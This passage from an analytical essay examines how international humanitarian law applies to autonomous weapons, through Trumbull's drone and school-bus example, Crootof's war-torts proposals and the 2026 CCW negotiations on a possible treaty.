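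This is a good answer for problems that testers have found. In Buchan's example, someone thought to test the vehicle in bad weather. Reviewers of an opaque system have less to guide their choice of tests, so they may leave the most important condition off the checklist.

If a weapon keeps learning after deployment, it is also unclear when its review is out of date. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. Buchan thinks the treaty requires a new review only after a material change, such as turning defensive cyber software into software that attacks an enemy's network. Because a weapon that learns could make such a change without its engineers knowing, someone would have to monitor it closely enough to notice, which in practice brings Buchan's rule closer to Australia's approach.

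Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 are parties to Additional Protocol I. States disclose so little about their reviews that outsiders can rarely tell whether reviewers tested a weapon in the conditions where an army later used it.

### The drone and the school buses

Trumbull argues in Articles of War that uncertainty in war is not new. For example, circumstances can change while a long-range missile is in flight. He accepts that an operator may sometimes not know why an autonomous weapon struck a particular target. In his view, whether such uncertainty makes an attack unlawful depends on the weapon, how the operator uses it and the surroundings.

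He illustrates this with an imaginary drone that loiters over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests, the drone recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull says that this looks like an unacceptable risk at first, given the modest value of destroying one vehicle. He then proposes three changes to how the operator uses the drone:

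- Launch it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus.
- Find out where the schools are and keep the drone at least 500 feet away from them, since buses usually park there overnight.
- In towns, use a smaller munition, so that a strike on a real armoured vehicle does less damage around it.

The measures address different legal problems. Flying at night makes a mistaken strike less deadly, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object. The exclusion zones make such a strike less likely. The smaller munition mainly limits the harm from strikes on the right target.

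Trumbull does not say how many vehicles of each kind are in the area, but the share of wrong identifications depends heavily on those numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, and that drones of this type inspect each vehicle once. On average, they will correctly identify 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 armoured vehicles and mistake 50 × 0.10 = 5 buses for armoured vehicles. About half of the vehicles they identify as armoured will therefore be school buses. If exclusion zones leave only one bus in the area, the expected number of wrong identifications falls to 0.1, or about 2 percent of all vehicles identified as armoured.

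The same sum shows what happens if the drone does worse in the field than in tests and mistakes three buses in ten:

| Buses in the area | Share of buses mistaken | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Wrong, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 4.95 | 5 | about 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 4.95 | 0.1 | about 2% |
| 50 | 30% | 4.95 | 15 | about 75% |
| 1 | 30% | 4.95 | 0.3 | about 6% |

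These figures support Trumbull's main point. The drone is equally accurate in the top two rows, but a commander could hardly justify using it in the first case and might well justify it in the second. Keeping buses out of the area also protects her somewhat if the estimated error rate is too low, because even if the rate tripled, the share of wrong identifications would stay fairly low.

But she can only work this out if she knows the error rate and has reason to think it will hold where she is fighting. Trumbull says that a system trained on synthetic data may perform "slightly differently" in new surroundings. The TNO detector, which was trained on real photographs, lost almost 30 points when the vehicles were camouflaged. That result suggests "slightly" is optimistic, though it doesn't measure how often a detector would mistake a bus for a tank, which is the figure the commander needs.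 She also needs figures for ambulances, tractors and anything else the drone might confuse with a tank, and she has to know where the buses are, since drivers may not leave them at school during a war.

Launching at night could change the error rate. A drone that uses an ordinary camera by day may need an infrared one after dark. Infrared depends less on visible light, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that infrared drone images differ substantially with time, place and weather, and that these differences make it hard for detectors that work in one setting to work in another. Testers would have to measure the rate again at night before the commander could rely on it.

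### Should the law itself set the limits?

Trumbull's three measures are sensible, but IHL does not list them. It requires feasible precautions but sets no maximum flight time or minimum distance from schools, so a less careful commander might decide that the measures were unnecessary. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use autonomous weapons. It also wants to require that people supervise these weapons effectively and can intervene and switch them off in time. It wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and one of its experts stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not seek a ban on all of them.

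In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Trumbull's drone would meet the first condition, because armoured vehicles are military by nature. But it could not fly over a town, even at night with all of Trumbull's precautions, because a parked school bus is a civilian object. The ICRC's rule would take away the commander's power to weigh the remaining risk, which Trumbull would leave to her.

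Wood thinks that critics ask too much of these weapons. He argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks rather than weapons, and that a bomb cannot distinguish anything. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes hits construction machinery is unlawful to use in some places and lawful in others. In his view, a commander should ask whether the weapon is "predictable enough" for the particular mission, and a less predictable weapon will meet that test for fewer missions.

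Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The attacker can either drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the command centre or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone will probably kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood assumes that the target is valuable enough to make even the bomb proportionate. He concludes that using the drone would be lawful, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal unless the attacker had a strong military reason to save the drone for another mission.

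One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally while the drone aims at them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. This reply is fairly convincing for a drone confined to one military building, but less so for one searching a wide area, because when it dives at a bus there may be no military objective nearby. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective, and "any tank in the area" is much less specific than a command centre.

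Wood's example is still a problem for the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, because the ban would rule out the drone and leave the attacker with the bomb. But Wood assumes that the attacker knows how many civilians the drone will kill by mistake. The technical evidence gives reason to doubt that a real attacker would know this, especially in a building unlike those in the tests. Fixed limits have an advantage here, because a commander can obey a rule to keep away from civilians without knowing the weapon's error rate. However, the rule will sometimes require her to give up an attack that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative.

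His reply also leaves out weapons that keep learning. In a footnote, he sets aside Blanchard and Taddeo's argument because they define autonomous weapons more narrowly, as systems that can learn or have other capabilities that eventually make them unpredictable. He is defending a broader class, and he considers many of the weapons in it extremely predictable. A commander might reasonably send a learning weapon against warships far from any civilian vessel, but near civilians she could rarely justify using one whose behaviour might have changed since it was last tested. For weapons that keep learning, then, the ICRC's ban would prohibit little that Trumbull's own test allows.

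## Who answers for unintended harm, and would new rules help?

Even a well-tested weapon, used carefully, will sometimes hit the wrong target. Suppose a commander sends a drone over an area where she has good reason to expect no civilians, and it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and kills the passengers. Trumbull's approach implies that the state may owe the passengers' families nothing, but Rebecca Crootof thinks the state should pay.

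### Crootof's case for regulation

Crootof (2015) agrees with much of Trumbull's position. *The Killer Robots Are Here* counts a weapon as autonomous if it can use force against a specific target without a person first approving that target. By this definition, states already have many such weapons, including fire-and-forget missiles and the Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo. Armed forces use these weapons lawfully and with little criticism, so she argues that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class. This is a good reply to the claim that they are all illegal, but the lawful use of a mine in deep water does not show that using a drone over a town would be lawful.

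She also doubts that a complete ban would work. Drawing on earlier attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to landmines, she lists eight features that make a ban more likely to succeed, such as the weapon being ineffective or armies having another way to do the same job. Only one of the eight, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She would rather states regulate the weapons now, through a treaty or less formal agreements.

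In two later articles on what she calls *war torts*, Crootof asks who answers for mistakes. War crimes require a guilty mind, so if an autonomous weapon shot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, no court could convict anyone of a war crime. Her remedy comes from tort law, the civil law under which people pay for harm they cause. The state that used the weapon would be strictly liable, meaning it would owe compensation even if nobody was at fault.

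In her 2016 article, Crootof defined a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law, so a state would owe nothing for a lawful attack. In her 2022 article, she dropped that limit and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whatever weapon they used.

### Who pays for the bus?

Trumbull holds that unintended harm violates IHL only if some human was reckless. If everyone involved with the drone took reasonable care, there was no violation and therefore no accountability gap. The state might choose to compensate the families, but it would have no duty to.

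Crootof's 2022 proposal would require the state to pay. Her 2016 proposal would do so only if a blameless strike on civilians can be a violation, which Trumbull denies. If he is right, the 2016 proposal fails in the cases she designed it for.

A state must make reparation for wrongful acts by its armed forces, even if nobody has been convicted. Trumbull relies on this duty, but it arises only if the state broke a rule, so a claim by victims' families still depends on whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle of distinction.

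Lawyers disagree about whether attacking civilians by mistake breaks the rule against directing attacks at them, as Pacholska (2022) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. Some point out that Additional Protocol I mentions intent in its definition of the grave breach of wilfully attacking civilians, but not in the basic rule. They infer that an attack on civilians breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. Others say that nobody can "direct" an attack at civilians without some intent, so a reasonable mistake does not break the rule. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in case law, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

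States often pay victims *ex gratia*, without admitting legal responsibility, and some scholars infer that states regard reasonable mistakes as lawful. Pacholska finds this inference unconvincing because states compensate victims of obvious violations in the same way.

She argues that the difficulty has little to do with AI. In her example, an automated gun guards a military base near the front. Villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires without human approval. In both versions, a court would have to decide whether attacking civilians by mistake can breach the principle of distinction.

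This supports Trumbull's claim that autonomy does not create a new gap in the law, though it does not help the villagers. The existing gap may also matter more in practice if armies come to rely on weapons whose errors are hard to trace to anyone.

Trumbull's "distributed knowledge problem" is more awkward for his view. The tester who knew about the sensor and the forecaster who knew about the fog need not have been reckless, but the state had both facts. One could reasonably say that it failed to take feasible precautions because it did not pass the information on. If every unintended violation requires a reckless human, though, the state escapes responsibility for its own poor organisation. Trumbull could avoid this result, with little change to his general argument, by keeping recklessness as the test for individuals and holding the state responsible for collective failures.

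Strict liability would go further. An army that had to pay for every bus its drones hit would have a reason to measure their error rates and keep them away from roads, even where IHL did not clearly require it. But the 2016 version covers only autonomous weapons. If it did cover reasonable mistakes, a state would pay for a drone's but not a pilot's, even if drones made fewer. The 2022 version covers all weapons, which makes it fairer but much more expensive. States that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to agree to pay for lawful harm in every war.

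### The treaty most states want

The proposals under discussion at the CCW aim mainly to prevent such strikes. They would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, a "two-tier" structure that Human Rights Watch called a valuable framework in a September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted fewer states, just over 70, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's own draft.

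The December 2025 version of the GGE's *Rolling Text* would bar states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, except for a few kept for training and developing countermeasures. It would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons. Much of this spells out what existing law already implies.

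The ICRC accepted a later draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted a treaty to add to IHL. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the proposed ban on weapons that target people by arguing that they might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers and that police forces might acquire them. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature because a civilian bus, for example, might carry soldiers for a while and then return to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

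That restriction would prevent a strike based on outdated information about a bus, but it would not stop a drone that targets only armoured vehicles from mistaking a bus for one. The ICRC's separate proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and civilian objects would do more.

Fixed limits would also make states answerable for more unintended harm. If a treaty prohibited flights over areas where civilians are present, a state that flew a drone there would break the treaty even if no one was reckless, and ordinary state responsibility would apply. New rules could therefore narrow the gap without strict liability, although the families would still have no claim if the state had obeyed every limit.

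### Trumbull's proposal of 2024

In July 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That October, Trumbull examined what it might contain: a ban on some category of weapon, a duty to keep humans in control, and duties to review and test weapons and train their users.

Trumbull thinks a categorical ban is unlikely to succeed. States disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. France reserves the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, while most states and the ICRC also include some existing missile defences. Weapons can also be autonomous to different degrees and in different functions, such as navigation or target identification. He attributes the danger to poor technology and careless use. A weapon that cannot always tell civilian from military objects may still be lawful far from a city.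 Major powers are also investing heavily in autonomous weapons because they can act much faster than people, whereas landmines have limited military value.

These objections have less force against the ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that target people, because that ban depends on what the weapon attacks. Trumbull gives weapons designed to target humans as an example of a category states might prohibit, but he does not discuss them separately.

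Trumbull is more sympathetic to a duty of human control or judgment. He finds some form of this duty "intuitively appealing", since a weapon that nobody can direct endangers civilians and has no military use. He does not think vagueness rules it out, because vague standards leave armed forces some discretion and become clearer through practice. The United States joined a 2021 statement affirming that humans need to exert control over weapons. Trumbull expects most states to insist on such a duty and calls it a "political imperative".

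Trumbull himself prefers binding duties of review, testing, risk assessment and training. A treaty could require reviews throughout a weapon's life, or before an army uses it in a new environment. That would help with domain shift and with weapons that keep learning.

Such duties would also bind states that do not have them now. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so its Article 36 does not oblige them to review new weapons, though the United States does so anyway. The main obstacle is political, because many states, especially in the Global South but also in Europe, fear that safeguards alone would make the weapons look legitimate. These states would almost certainly reject a treaty without a prohibition or a duty of human control.

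The CCW's Protocol V, on explosives left behind after wars, has a non-binding annex of good practices. Trumbull suggests that negotiators could write a similar annex for autonomous weapons. It could recommend limits on the area and time in which a weapon operates, or devices that switch it off.

He advises the United States to help shape a treaty, even if it never joins. A treaty written without US involvement could damage the country's reputation, complicate joint operations with allies and stigmatise weapons that the treaty itself permits. He also urges supporters of a treaty to be realistic. They could write an ambitious one without the military powers, as supporters of the nuclear weapons ban did, but he thinks it would do little for the foreseeable future to deter those powers from developing autonomous weapons.

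### Has he changed his mind about the law?

One can read the 2024 article as a concession. In 2020 Trumbull wanted states to agree on non-binding good practices, but by 2024 he wanted some of them to be binding. He urged the United States to acknowledge that "new rules may be warranted" for weapons that nobody contemplated in 1977, when states adopted Additional Protocol I. His argument also relies on commanders judging weapons sensibly, which they cannot do unless someone has examined the weapons. If five military powers have no treaty duty to conduct such reviews, existing law does not secure something his argument needs.

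The other reading is that he was giving political advice. He says the United States may reasonably argue that full compliance with IHL should ease concerns about autonomous weapons, but he objects that this position doesn't account for domestic politics in other countries or the "expressive function of international law", meaning its role in stating shared values. He writes that the GGE would ideally develop shared understandings and good practices and identify gaps in the law before anyone negotiated new rules, but he recommended taking part because a treaty seemed inevitable.

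The political reading fits Trumbull's position on the rules on attacks better than his proposal on reviews. He never says in the article that distinction, proportionality and precautions fail to cover autonomous weapons. But politics does not fully explain his proposal on reviews, which he says would improve the protection of civilians. A defender of existing law could answer that the duty of precautions already makes it unlawful to send an untested weapon into a town, but that duty applies when somebody plans or carries out an attack. It does not clearly require officials to examine a weapon years earlier or to repeat the examination after a software update. Trumbull can therefore hold that IHL supplies the right test for an attack and that too few states have a legal duty to collect the information needed to apply it.

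### What states agreed in 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after states had weakened the draft considerably. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They reportedly removed:

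- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack

Human Rights Watch said that the final version also dropped references to explainability and traceability. In August, the ICRC had called the draft's passages on predictability and reliability essential. The final text still includes the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

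The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records delegations' reactions to the result. Brazil regretted that the text no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria complained about last-minute changes by a few delegations. Singapore welcomed the outcome and warned, much as Trumbull had, that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states that develop the weapons did not join.

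At that meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for several more years of detailed work on how IHL applies, without rejecting an instrument outright. It said that the group had not had time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice in the meantime.

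The dispute over reviews is directly relevant to Trumbull's proposal. In another automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey, one of the five states Trumbull had named, said on 4 September that each state would carry out the legal reviews in the text according to its own obligations, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Turkey also said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, so it accepted the text on the understanding that its own duties would not change.

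The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that it launch negotiations, but The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported beforehand that the US and Russia looked set to resist. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States did not agree to negotiate a treaty or to make any accord binding. Activists accused both the US and Russia of blocking stronger language, but advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction over the years. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could have stopped a stronger mandate alone.

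The United States followed Trumbull's advice to take an active part. It sent about ten legal experts to the September session, according to the Post. Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin wrote that it also formally approached at least six countries for support for its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington wanted consensus.

But Trumbull wanted the United States to use its influence to promote binding duties of review, testing and training. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington, like Moscow, instead favours national guidelines over binding international rules. Trumbull had also suggested that the United States build on its own policies to win trust. Several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*,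 an account of the Post's report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In June, President Trump had given the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive. A treaty duty of the kind Trumbull proposed would be harder for a single government to rewrite.
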